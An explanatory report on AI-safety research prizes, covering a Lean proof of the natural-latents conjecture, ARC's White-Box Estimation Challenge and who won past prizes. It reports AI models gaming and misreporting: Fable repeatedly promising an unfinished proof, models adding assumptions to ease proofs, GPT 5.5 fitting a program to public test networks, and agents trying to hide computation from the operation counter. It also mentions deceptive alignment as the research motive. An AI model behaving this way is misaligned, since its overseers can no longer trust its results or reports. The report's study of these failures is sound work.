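To prove the general case, they hoped to use a bound that Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, had derived from the copy and constant latents. Any two variables have a deterministic latent with an error of at most

min[I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁)]

It would then be enough to show that no stochastic latent can have an error much smaller than this. A reader pointed out a counterexample. If two observations are lists of random bits with identical first halves and unrelated second halves, the shared half is a natural latent with no error. But each of the three quantities equals the number of bits in half a list, which can be as large as you like. Harwood and Gillen accepted the point. In January 2026 they reported that they had no good leads on a general proof and guessed that an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or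 two.

### The proof in Lean

It took seven months. Lorell spent about a month on different ways of getting language models to state the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, and then to prove it. The result, which he announced on 11 August 2026, covers any two variables that take finitely many values. For every such pair there is a function Γ of the two variables such that, for any latent Λ,

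I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ 1771 × [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)]

The left side adds up the errors of Γ as a deterministic latent, and the right side adds up the errors of Λ as a stochastic one. Γ depends only on the two variables, so the same Γ works for every Λ.

If each stochastic error is at most ε, the deterministic errors add up to at most 5,313ε. This meets the terms of *$500 Bounty Problem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), except perhaps in the size of the constant. A factor this large often makes the bound uninformative. For the two batches of 1,000 coin tosses, the unknown bias is a stochastic latent whose errors add up to about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1,771 bits, but a constant latent has a total error of only 3.9 bits.

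Other people soon lowered the constant, also with language models. A reader using Anthropic's model Fable brought it down to 698, and a later contribution brought it to 96, apparently the lowest published so far. Lorell had expected a true value of about 1.84 because his tests kept giving that number, but the reader who had reached 698 then posted a lower bound of 1.948. The best possible constant is therefore between 1.948 and 96, and Lorell would like to reach 2 to 5. Someone opened a prediction market on how low the constant would get by the end of September.

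The reader also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to prove a version for any number of variables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

Another person had spent about two weeks prompting Fable to prove the same conjecture. The model claimed a result with a large constant, but the person did not trust it and asked for a Lean version. For another week, Fable kept finding and repairing flaws and saying it would finish in a couple more sessions. The person gave up without a complete Lean proof, unsure how much of the argument was real or whether it could be finished.

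### Adding the errors up

One reader disliked the theorem's use of sums. They wanted a deterministic latent that explains at least as much of the connection between X₁ and X₂ as the stochastic one does, with redundancy errors at most a fixed multiple larger. Someone else posted a counterexample that Claude Opus 5 had produced.

In this counterexample X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy that is wrong with some fixed probability, here 10%. The stochastic latent equals X₁ with probability λ and is blank otherwise. With λ = 0.01, the errors in bits are:

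| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, added | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ with probability 0.01, otherwise blank | 0.5257 | 0.0047 | 0.5304 |
| A constant | 0.5310 | 0 | 0.5310 |
| A copy of X₁ | 0 | 0.4690 | 0.4690 |

The constant latent has a mediation error 0.0053 bits above that of the stochastic latent, so it is ruled out if the mediation error may not exceed the stochastic latent's. Any other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times those of the stochastic latent. In general the multiple is 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ shrinks, so no constant factor can bound it.

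The stochastic latent and the constant have almost the same total error, and the copy has a lower total than both. A stochastic latent can choose at random between two deterministic ones and so reach any compromise between their errors, which lets it meet a cap that a deterministic latent may narrowly miss. If the cap allows even a small fixed excess, the constant meets it once λ is small enough, and this family of examples no longer poses a difficulty. The reader who had asked for the exact cap agreed that it was impossible and began working on a weaker version.

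### What a machine check settles

Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions someone has typed in, and it can list the axioms a proof depends on. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026), whose own theorems have been formalized in Lean, explains that this list reveals any step skipped with a placeholder, because only Lean's three standard axioms should appear. Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the version with the constant 698 from scratch and reported no placeholders and only those three axioms.

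Lean cannot confirm that the formal statement is the one people had in mind. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* mentions a convention that counts an infinite divergence as 0, which would make a latent with infinite error look perfect. The paper avoids this by using only quantities whose divergence is finite. The errors in Lorell's theorem are also finite, because X₁ and X₂ take finitely many values. A formal proof can also cover less than the theorem it accompanies. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) includes a Lean version of its main theorem, written with generative AI, that assumes the result of the information-theoretic part of the argument instead of proving it. The paper states this, but someone who saw only that the code compiled might not notice.

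The same thing happened in the work on natural latents. The reader who had extended the theorem to any number of variables checked the formal statement and was happy with it, but then realised that it was about a weaker kind of natural latent, one that can be recovered only from all the variables except one. They had meant the kind that can be recovered from any single variable, and they later proved that version too. Claude Opus 5 pointed out that the new constant, 698, applied to an intermediate quantity, while the main theorems in the files still had 1771.

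Some readers had AI models check Lorell's proof for tricks, and the models reported none. Another reader replied that this was weak evidence, because a model that reads a cheating proof may start reasoning like the model that wrote it. Someone else had seen models add assumptions to make a proof easier.

The best check came from a reader who had stated the conjecture in Lean, without using AI, before Lorell's announcement. A small amount of extra code derived this version from Lorell's files, and the reader then ran the result through Comparator, a tool that is harder to fool than Lean's ordinary check. The reader therefore had to trust only their own statement of the problem and the checking software, not any of the text the models had written.

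Organisers could judge a bounty the same way, by publishing the formal statement in advance and paying for any proof that passes. Wentworth and Lorell believed their own flawed informal proof for about eight weeks, and had an entrant sent them the same argument, they might well have paid for it. The faulty approximation would have failed at once in Lean, because nobody could have proved it accurate. Few mathematicians would write a long Lean proof by hand for $500, but language models have made this much less of an obstacle. Organisers would still have to get the statement right and decide in advance how large a constant to accept. This kind of check also works only for problems that can be stated exactly, which rules out eliciting latent knowledge as ARC posed it.

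### A proof nobody has read

Lorell did not write out the proof in ordinary prose, joking that it was unfit "for even impolite human company". He had not carefully examined how it worked, which he described as both a drawback and a selling point of using Lean.

Wentworth and Lorell can now switch to deterministic latents without losing generality whenever the stochastic errors are small enough for the constant not to matter. But the Lean proof has not yet replaced the failed 2025 proof's explanation of why the conjecture should be true, in which overlapping values of a latent turn out to be interchangeable. Lorell would also very much like a practical way to construct Γ, which the Lean proof does not provide.

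One reader asked whether the proof was ugly because mathematicians lack a theory that would make it short, or because the conjecture is not a natural one. Lorell did not know, but hoped a simpler proof would show which. He wants a smaller constant for the same reason. If the true value is about 2, he expects a proof with a constant of 500 to rely on arguments that have little to do with why the theorem holds. The person who had given up on Fable promised to spend as long as it takes to understand a proof with a small constant.

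The sponsors do not appear to have paid anyone for the April conjecture, or to have reopened the offer when their own proof failed. One of the sponsors finally proved the theorem, and the readers who improved the constant had no prize to work for. Harwood and Gillen found a mistake in the sponsors' own work, but the terms promised nothing for that. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, paid for Harwood's part in the work that followed.

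## The 2026 contest to predict a neural network's output from its weights

ARC and AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random neural network and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer, using no more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. A computer measures how far each entry is from the right answer, rather than only passing or failing it as a Lean check does, so entrants can improve a little at a time.

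In a footnote to the announcement, ARC describes its earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda" than this one. It doesn't say which description applies to which prize, but "pedagogical" fits the ELK contest best and "less central" fits the matrix questions.

### Why ARC wants to work from the weights

Running a network on many inputs is the obvious way to learn what it does, but this can miss rare behavior. If a system does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a developer who tries a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. ARC also fears that a capable system may recognize that it is being tested.

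Training has the same weakness, as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains. Developers normally adjust a network according to its results on sampled inputs, so if the dangerous event never comes up, training does nothing to prevent it. If they could calculate the event's probability from the weights, they could train the network to make it rarer without seeing it happen. ARC hopes such calculations would eventually expose *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well throughout training while pursuing some other goal.

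*White-box* methods use a network's weights, and *black-box* methods only run the network. Nobody can yet do the white-box calculation for a real AI system. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a network with random weights, where all training starts, and the inductive step would update the estimate after each small change that training makes. The contest covers only the base case. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder, because training creates particular patterns in the weights that a method designed for random networks would miss. ARC suspects that the method would need extra "advice" pointing to these patterns. If nobody finds a way to supply it, the winning algorithms will have little to do with alignment.

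### Two ways to estimate an average

The contest uses a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. If each layer has n neurons, the input is a list of n numbers drawn from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, applies *ReLU*, which replaces a negative sum with zero, and passes on the result. The organisers draw each weight at random with mean 0 and variance 2/n, then fix the weights. The entrant has to find averages over the inputs for that particular network.

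The black-box method is to draw k random inputs, run the network on each and average the results. If an activation has standard deviation s, the typical error of this average is s/√k, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

The other method, *mechanistic estimation*, calculates the averages from the weights without running the network on sampled inputs. For the first layer this is easy to do by hand. A neuron there computes

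z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

before the ReLU. The x's are independent and normal, so z is exactly normal with mean 0, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights. There are n of these, each about 2/n on average, so the variance is about 2 and the standard deviation σ is about √2, or 1.41. Cutting off the negative half of a normal distribution leaves an average of

σ/√(2π) ≈ 1.41/2.51 ≈ 0.56

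For a particular neuron, one adds up its actual squared weights. If the sum is 2.2 instead of 2, the average activation is 0.59. This calculation is exact and takes a few hundred operations, whereas sampling would need about 6,800 runs to get a typical error of 0.01.

From the second layer on, z no longer has mean 0, because its inputs are activations, which are never negative. Its mean μ is the weighted sum of the averages from the first layer. A first-layer activation has a variance of about 0.68, so if the activations were independent, z would have a variance of about 2 × 0.68 and a standard deviation σ of about 1.17. If z is roughly normal, its average after the ReLU is

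μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. For a neuron with μ = 0.8, this gives 0.97, and for one with μ = −0.8 it gives 0.17. One can carry on in this way to the last layer.

But z is only roughly normal, and the activations are not independent, because all the first-layer neurons receive the same input. With 256 neurons per layer, the correlation between two of them is typically about 0.06, positive or negative. Each correlation is small, but there are 32,640 pairs, and their combined effect on later layers is not small. A better method therefore passes covariances through the network as well as means.

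It can go further by tracking higher *cumulants*, quantities that describe a distribution's shape. The means are the first-order cumulants and the covariances are the second-order ones. Third-order cumulants describe lopsidedness, including lopsidedness that appears only when three neurons are considered together. Fourth-order cumulants describe, among other things, how heavy the tails are. All cumulants beyond the second order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from normal. Tracking them takes a lot of computation and memory, because for 256 neurons a full table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries and a fourth-order table has 4.3 billion.

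ARC had proposed this method, *cumulant propagation*, in its 2022 paper on heuristic arguments.

### What ARC could already do

In May 2026 ARC published a much improved version in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). For networks of a fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². The paper's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n, apart from a constant. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, which ReLU is not, and requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n².

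The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K and has an error of about 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. To reach that accuracy, Wu and colleagues had to treat a neuron's relationship with itself separately from its relationships with other neurons. A rough formula is accurate enough for the covariance of two different neurons, which is small and shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's variance does not shrink, so the rough formula would leave an error at any width. When they removed this correction and another for odd values of K, the error stopped falling with width.

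They also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions were around 1,000 times as accurate as sampling for the same number of operations, and with four hidden layers they were 10 to 100 times as accurate. In running time, however, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise the code.

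The result most relevant to ARC's purpose is Wu and colleagues' estimate of the probability that a neuron's value exceeds a high threshold, which is a rare event. With the same number of operations, sampling allowed only 5,695 runs, which is nearly useless for an event that happens once in 570,000 runs. The algorithm's typical error for such events was under 30% of the true probability. It did better than every other method they tried until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer.

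They used the estimates to train a small random network to imitate another, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the algorithm is reliable only for random networks, and the network they were training had stopped being random.

The methods get worse with depth. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracks fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

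c × (L/n)ᴷ

where c depends only on K. Doubling the number of layers would then multiply the limit by 8 if K is 3 and by 16 if K is 4. At large depth, they do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling even for random networks.

ARC was "very confident" that others could improve on these algorithms, and it set the contest at the point where the algorithms began to fail. Language models are rapidly getting better at improving a solution against a clear score, and ARC also wanted to see whether they could make progress on one of its own problems. It encouraged entrants to use the models as much as they liked.

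### The score

AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the contest's official page, gives the rules. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, although ARC expects the best algorithms to be mechanistic. The computer scores only the last layer. For each test network, it compares the entry's estimates with averages from a very long sampling run and calculates

score = mean squared error × max(f, C/B)

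where C is the number of operations the program used, B is the budget, and lower scores are better. The factor f stops entrants from winning with a very cheap but inaccurate program. On the official page f is 0.5, but contestants in the later Phase 1 worked with 0.1. If a program goes over budget or crashes, the computer uses zeros in place of its estimates. Their squared error is more than a million times that of a good entry, so one failure in a hundred networks is enough to ruin a submission.

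As long as C/B is above f, a plain sampler cannot improve its score by using more of the budget, because doubling the number of runs halves the squared error but also doubles C/B. In Phase 1, plain sampling therefore scored about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ at almost any budget. To do better, an entrant had to get more accuracy out of each run, use less compute per run, or avoid sampling.

The contest has a warm-up round and two phases with prizes:

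| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer (n) | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers (L) | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| L/n | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Main prizes | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The budget in every round allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network, so plain sampling can use about the same number of samples each time. The difficulty varies much more for cumulant methods. If the conjecture is right, the limit on the error with K = 3 is 64 times higher in Phase 1 than in the warm-up, and 512 times lower in Phase 2 than in Phase 1.

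AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced in June that Phase 1 prizes had been added to the original plan, bringing the total to over $150,000. The three best scores in Phase 1 earn $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000, and the best algorithmic idea earns $10,000. The Phase 2 prizes are twice as large. People who report bugs or publish useful write-ups can also win community prizes, typically of $500 to $5,000. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, winners must release their code under an open-source licence or lose the prize to the next eligible team.

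### A prize for the idea

An entrant can get a good score through careful engineering without teaching ARC anything about neural networks. ARC therefore awards the algorithmic prize at its own discretion, to the method it thinks most improves its understanding of white-box estimation for random networks.

The Alignment Research Center is less interested in heavy use of sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance optimisation, and opaque code optimised by a language model, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026). But a clever sampling method still counts if it depends on an interesting observation about the network's structure, and so does code written by a language model if people can work out what it does.

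Entrants must submit a written explanation for one graded submission, and they get an extra week after the phase closes to write it. ARC expects to start with the highest-scoring submissions, so it may never read about a good idea in a slow program. It expects to choose the submission whose new mechanistic ideas improve most on known methods.

Entrants must be open about their use of language models, and they should label any explanation they have not checked as guesswork. If ARC notices dubious claims made with too much confidence, it may skip the submission. This rule addresses a problem that ARC did not have in its earlier contests. An entrant can now win on score with a program that nobody understands, and can ask a language model for a plausible explanation of why it works.

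### Averaging over a fixed set of directions

Phase 1 opened on 18 June and had closed by 18 August. Many contestants then published their methods on AIcrowd's forum. One of the clearest accounts is skye_nygaard's *Fixed grid of directions instead of random sampling* (2026).

In a network of this kind, doubling the input doubles every activation, so the input's length contributes a known factor and the hard part is averaging over all directions, which form a sphere in 256 dimensions. For some averages, a small set of well-chosen directions gives an exact answer. On a circle, six directions spaced 60 degrees apart give the exact average of any polynomial of degree five or less, but six random directions usually do not. The entry uses 66,048 directions that have the same property in 256 dimensions, taken from the coordinate axes and the *Kerdock code*, a construction from the theory of error-correcting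 codes.

A network's output is not a polynomial, so the answer is still approximate, but it was more accurate than one from the same amount of random sampling. skye_nygaard reduced the computation by using a matrix multiplication method that needs fewer multiplications than the schoolbook one. In tests on the same 100 networks, this cut the share of the budget used from 98.9% to 64.3% and left the error almost unchanged. skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* reports a graded score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about a quarter of plain sampling's. That score ranked only 47th on the public leaderboard when the forum post appeared.

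skye_nygaard then asked how much a better set of directions could help. A computer-assisted proof, which AI had produced, gave the answer for any fixed set with positive weights: the best possible one would reduce the error by no more than about 0.023%. Allowing negative weights could gain at most 6.3%. Nobody has independently verified this proof, though another contestant obtained almost exactly the same first figure. If the figures are right, contestants can't go much further by choosing better directions in advance, and any method that does much better has to use the particular network it is given.

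The directions don't depend on the network's weights, so the method is not really white-box estimation. ARC's guidelines allow clever sampling, but the method relies on the structure of the sphere and of ReLU, and it is hard to see how that structure would carry over to a trained network or to rare events.

### One team, two entries

Team Puffi's two kinds of entry show how different the two prizes can be. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes one submission as an attempt at "something from a more mechanistic side" and another as an attempt at the best score.

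The mechanistic entry builds on ARC's algorithm with K = 3. Tracking fourth-order cumulants in full takes too much computation, so the team reconstructs them in each layer from a few quantities that it does track. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey that the contestant wrote with the help of a language model, gives the results of the team's tests on 30 networks. The method had 77% less error than ARC's algorithm with K = 3, and 48% less than the version with K = 4 while using roughly 1/200 of the computation. The entry scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, two and a half times worse than plain sampling, though its gains over ARC's algorithm look like the kind of improvement ARC had asked for.

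The other entry combines 66,048 fixed directions with a correction. The program runs the directions through the first layers and compares their average at layer 9 with a mechanistic estimate for that layer. A gap between the two suggests that the chosen directions are a slightly unrepresentative sample. The program calculates how this gap would affect the last layer and subtracts three-quarters of the effect. According to jamesrahenry, the correction reduced the error by 17.6% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, gives the entry's score as 9.09 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times better than the mechanistic entry's.

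Mechanistic estimation therefore helped in Phase 1 through the correction. By layer 32 its estimates were too inaccurate to compete with sampling, but at layer 9 they were accurate enough to improve a sampler.

### Why sampling led in Phase 1

Some contestants tried to find out how well mechanistic methods could do on the Phase 1 networks. jamesrahenry reports that the contestant trim_qewas replaced the estimated means and covariances in one such method with the true values at every layer. The method would then have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, about fifth place on the leaderboard at the time. Entrants could not use the true values in the contest, but the result sets a limit on methods that track only means and covariances.

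jamesrahenry compared mechanistic estimates with plain sampling at several widths and depths, allowing each the same number of operations. At width 256 and depth 32 they were about level. In narrow networks with 64 neurons per layer, sampling was already ahead before depth 24. In networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the mechanistic estimates stayed ahead until at least depth 48. This agrees with the pattern Wu and colleagues had conjectured, though the comparison used a simple version of each method and many contestants had much better samplers.

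The scores below are in units of 10⁻⁷, and lower is better.

| Phase 1 entry | Approach | Public score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Random inputs | 6.5 |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic entry | Cumulants | 16.5 |
| skye_nygaard | Fixed directions | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi, best-scoring entry | Fixed directions with a mechanistic correction | 0.91 |
| ednacob, public leader | Unpublished by 18 August | 0.18 |

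ednacob's entry is hard to explain. Its error is about a fifth of what the best fixed sets of directions achieve, and it uses about half the budget. If the proofs about fixed directions hold, ednacob has probably found some way of adapting to each network. In another contestant's experiment, combining the groups of directions with different weights for each network could have removed most of the error, but the weights depended on knowing the right answer. jamesrahenry suspects that ednacob found a legitimate way to choose them. Without a write-up, nobody outside the contest's organisers can tell.

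### Fitting the test and gaming the counter

The leaderboard had shown two even better scores, 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, hundreds to thousands of times better than plain sampling. Both disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the entries at the end of Phase 1. jamesrahenry found no published technique that could account for these scores and noted that AIcrowd had removed them without explaining them.

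Entrants can get an impossible score without a better algorithm, either by writing a program that works only on the test networks or by writing one that does more arithmetic than the organisers count.

marius_binner, in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, suspected the former in another submission. AIcrowd tests each entry on 50 public networks, which contestants can download, and 50 private ones. The suspicious program used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. A program that recognised a public network could treat it differently, for example by using answers that its author had stored in advance. The organisers replied that public scores do not decide the prizes. After each phase they run the chosen submissions again on new networks that nobody has seen, and they rank the teams by those results alone.

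Even when entrants are honest, their AI models can take shortcuts. During the warm-up, one contestant noticed a sudden improvement and asked a second language model to check GPT 5.5's work. The check showed that GPT 5.5 had fitted the program to the public networks. skye_nygaard, who ran about ten AI agents at once, complained that they wanted to cheat by finding ways to do computation that the contest would not measure.

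AIcrowd built a library called *flopscope*, which performs arithmetic for the contestant's program and counts the operations. ARC warned that contestants could cheat this tool, for example by changing the counts held in memory, and made them responsible for not doing so. Flopscope also miscounted some operations. A contestant called mliston disclosed that, for a certain way of multiplying large arrays, it counted the multiplications but not the additions, which roughly doubled the number of samples an entry could use within its limit on operations. mliston's best public score depended on this error, and mliston did not choose that submission for the final ranking.

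AIcrowd also changed how it counted computation during Phase 1, so that calculations in double precision, which keep more digits, counted twice as much as those in single precision. This affected honest entries too. The score of a mechanistic method in *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* rose from 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.77 × 10⁻⁶, although its estimates had not changed.

In Phase 1 contestants could also do arithmetic outside flopscope. AIcrowd counted each second of it as 10¹¹ operations. This overcounted the work done by ordinary Python code, which one contestant found took up 0.4% of the program's running time but 12% of its counted operations. Code that ran faster than 10¹¹ operations a second would be undercounted.

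AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) removed this option. Programs must now do all their arithmetic through flopscope, because AIcrowd can meaningfully compare accuracy for a fixed amount of computation only if it counts everyone's computation the same way. The rules ban compiled code, additional threads, and any calculation carried out while flopscope is busy. A program may spend up to 0.4 seconds per network on other work, such as deciding which operation to call next, but doing meaningful arithmetic in that time breaks the rules even if the program stays below the limit. Automated checks examine every submission, and a person reviews cases they cannot settle. Teams may submit only 10 times a day, down from 50.

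These rules make the contest fairer, but someone has to decide what counts as arithmetic and what counts as data. Contestants can still include stored tables, for example, but ARC may disqualify an entry if it thinks a file is not genuinely data.

### Phase 2 and the missing results

The best methods in Phase 1 had tended to be variations on sampling, so the organisers also made the Phase 2 networks four times as wide and half as deep to let methods like cumulant propagation compete. They expect the growth of errors with depth to remain a challenge at 16 layers.

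The change seems to have had the intended effect. By 10 September, the leading public entries in Phase 2 had mean squared errors of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and used about 15% of the budget. One contestant came close to that accuracy with a mechanistic method that tracks third-order cumulants and approximates the fourth, though it used about a quarter of the budget. This is some evidence that ARC's approach works better than sampling in wide, fairly shallow networks, as its paper had claimed. But the new network shape also moved the contest away from the deep networks on which the methods had failed.

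As of October 2026, the organisers do not appear to have announced the winners of either phase. When AIcrowd opened Phase 2, it said it was still rerunning the Phase 1 entries on new networks and would announce the prizes once it had decided them, so ednacob's lead is provisional. AIcrowd has not published a count of teams. The nearest figure comes from jamesrahenry's comparison of the leaderboard before and after the final rescore, which covered 147 entries present in both.

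Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, and write-ups for the algorithmic prize are due a week later. According to a contestant who asked about payment, the organisers will name the winners on 15 November. Before teams choose their final submissions, the organisers plan to correct some of the pricing errors that participants have reported and rescore the affected entries, so the Phase 2 rankings may still change.

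## Who entered, and how many new ideas came from outsiders

The seven offers have paid out about $400,000 so far, a little over two-thirds of it in ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In the table, R marks a figure that organisers or entrants reported, I marks one inferred from their announcements, and U marks an unpublished one. All the years come from the organisers.

| Offer | Year | Money offered | Money paid | Entries | People paid | Documented outsiders among them | New ideas organisers acknowledged |
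|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 2017–19 | At least $35,000 (I) | $60,000 (I) | About 100 (I) | 14 (I) | 1 (R) | 2 (R) |
| ELK contest | 2022 | $5,000 to $50,000 per winner (R) | $274,000 (R) | 197 (R) | At least 33 (I) | U | "Several" (R) |
| AI Alignment Awards | 2022–23 | Up to $100,000 per prize (R) | $66,000 or $67,000 (I) | 118 (R) | 14 or 15 (I) | U | 1 (R) |
| Matrix completion | 2023 | $5,000 for a solution to either question (R) | $1,500 (I) | U | 4 (R) | 2 (I) | Up to 3 (I) |
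| Natural latents, April | 2025 | $500 (R) | $0 (I) | U | 0 (I) | 0 (I) | 1, after closing (R) |
| Natural latents, May | 2025 | $500, or $1,000 if it also settled April (R) | $0 (I) | U | 0 (I) | 0 (I) | None announced (I) |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge | 2026 | Over $150,000 (R) | U | At least 147 (R) | U | U | U |

The ELK figure excludes the recipients of the 24 honourable mentions, because ARC did not name them. The matrix figure of three includes every contribution that won a partial prize from ARC. ARC called these contributions useful but did not say that each was new to it.

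A little over 60 different people won money under a name or pseudonym. There is good evidence that three of them were outsiders. Alexander Turner described his own circumstances when he first won, and Elad Hazan of Princeton and Shalev Ben-David of Waterloo held university posts in computer science. Tracing the winners' careers would probably reveal more outsiders, since ARC and AI Alignment Awards gave no affiliations.

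The winners' names also show how small the field was. The Alignment Research Center's list of ELK winners includes Thane Ruthenis, who won the largest prize for goal misgeneralization a year later. Another ELK winner, Carl Shulman, published an essay with Elliott Thornley in March 2023, a few months before Thornley won the top prize for the shutdown problem.

### Three groups of entrants

People already in the field did best when the organisers set no problem. They won most of the money in the AI Alignment Prize and wrote both entries that the organisers called new. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, praised Scott Garrabrant for breaking down Goodhart's law "in this new way" and called Caspar Oesterheld's angle of attack new. Oesterheld, of the Foundational Research Institute, had studied which rules for making decisions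 would emerge in settings such as reinforcement learning. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, who also had ties to the field, found the most serious error in any of the offers, which invalidated the proof that the sponsors had used to close the April bounty on natural latents.

Established specialists from other fields are easiest to identify among the people who answered ARC's matrix questions. They sent partial results. Angell (2024) answered a weaker version after the offer closed and cited ARC's announcement that nobody had won.

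People who knew the literature of another field also made a contribution that took less work, which was to point organisers to existing research. Hazan did this for ARC, and a reader pointed out existing work on the one idea that a judge of the AI Alignment Awards had called new.

Turner entered his work on whitelisting for the AI Alignment Prize in a comment on the second-round results. Another commenter then linked to articles on whitelists and on keeping an AI system's actions reversible, explaining that they were not an entry because they had first appeared ten years earlier. An idea that is new to the organisers may therefore already be known to others. But specialists could not tell ARC much about the literature on matrix completion, because it had already looked at it. In the comments on its offer, ARC said that most of this work was about finding completions with particular properties,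 and that its techniques did not look promising for a much faster algorithm.

Thornley falls between insider and outsider. He was a philosopher, and on a forum profile under the name EJT he wrote that his work had mostly been about the moral importance of future generations but would from then on mostly be about AI. His fellowship at the Center for AI Safety came before the prize, so the prize rewarded a move he had already begun. His training still shaped what he contributed, because incomplete preferences are an old topic in philosophy and economics. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a participant in a 2023 training programme for alignment researchers defended the idea against John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that an agent with such preferences would choose strategies that are worse than an available alternative whatever happens.

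The two big contests were aimed at students and newcomers. AI Alignment Awards asked readers to tell student mailing lists, online groups and any friend who was good at puzzles. The announcement still missed some people, including one who congratulated the winners but had never heard of the contest. Newcomers probably sent many of the entries, but we cannot say how many, and they are hard to find among the winners. Their most solid contribution may be Maximilian Snyder's impossibility proof, if Snyder was a newcomer.

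Many ELK entrants submitted ideas that ARC had already addressed in print. Some proposed adding sensors to the vault or making the sensors harder to tamper with, and many proposed using AI assistants to help people label the training data. This is to be expected, since people learning a problem tend to think of the obvious solutions first.

### Recruits or ideas

Some people think prizes mainly find and train recruits. If they are right, a contest can succeed without producing anything new. Entrants will mostly repeat known ideas, but some will keep working on the problem and a few will take jobs in the field. Organisers will also care more about who enters than about what they submit.

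Several organisers described attracting people as a goal of their prizes. When Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced the second round of winners, they told entrants that "your participation is the whole point". Wasil and Jimenez listed three hopes for AI Alignment Awards. The first was to find promising researchers, and the last was to make progress on the two problems.

There is also some evidence that the prizes prompted people to start working on alignment. One reader of the first AI Alignment Prize results said the prize had spurred them to put real effort into the subject, for reasons that had little to do with the money. They guessed that they had taken it as a sign that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs. They had ignored the original announcement and became interested only when they saw the list of winners, possibly because they had once argued with one of them online and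 thought of that person as an equal. Another reader might have entered the first round if they had realised that a blog post could win. Both already read the site where the organisers posted, so the prize reached people at the edge of the field rather than complete outsiders.

We have only a handful of cases for judging whether prizes led to careers in the field, such as Jacob Hilton's later job at ARC, and each of these people might have joined without a prize. Slepnev said he had got into the subject much as Turner had, by thinking about it for fun in his spare time.

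One entrant guessed that between 100 and 500 people engaged with ELK. If so, ARC's $274,000 came to roughly $550 to $2,740 per person, including those who would have read ARC's report without a prize. Whether this is good value depends on the alternatives. In the comments on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, one person argued that AI safety camps, where newcomers work on research projects together, had been significantly more effective than the AI Alignment Prize, but gave no figures.

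The other view is that prizes bring in ideas the field lacked. If so, the new contributions would come mostly from people the organisers did not know, and the organisers would change their plans in response. More precise problems would also do better, because outsiders can work on them without first learning how people in the field think.

The matrix bounties fit this view best. ARC spent $1,500 on them, less than it paid the average ELK prizewinner, and changed the terms of its offer after reading the analysis by Jacob Stavrianos and Somsubhro Bagchi. The ELK contest cost more than 180 times as much and gave ARC only "several" new ideas. Each new idea probably cost much less in the matrix bounties, but their questions were narrower, and learning that a side question is hard may be worth less than a new idea about the main one.

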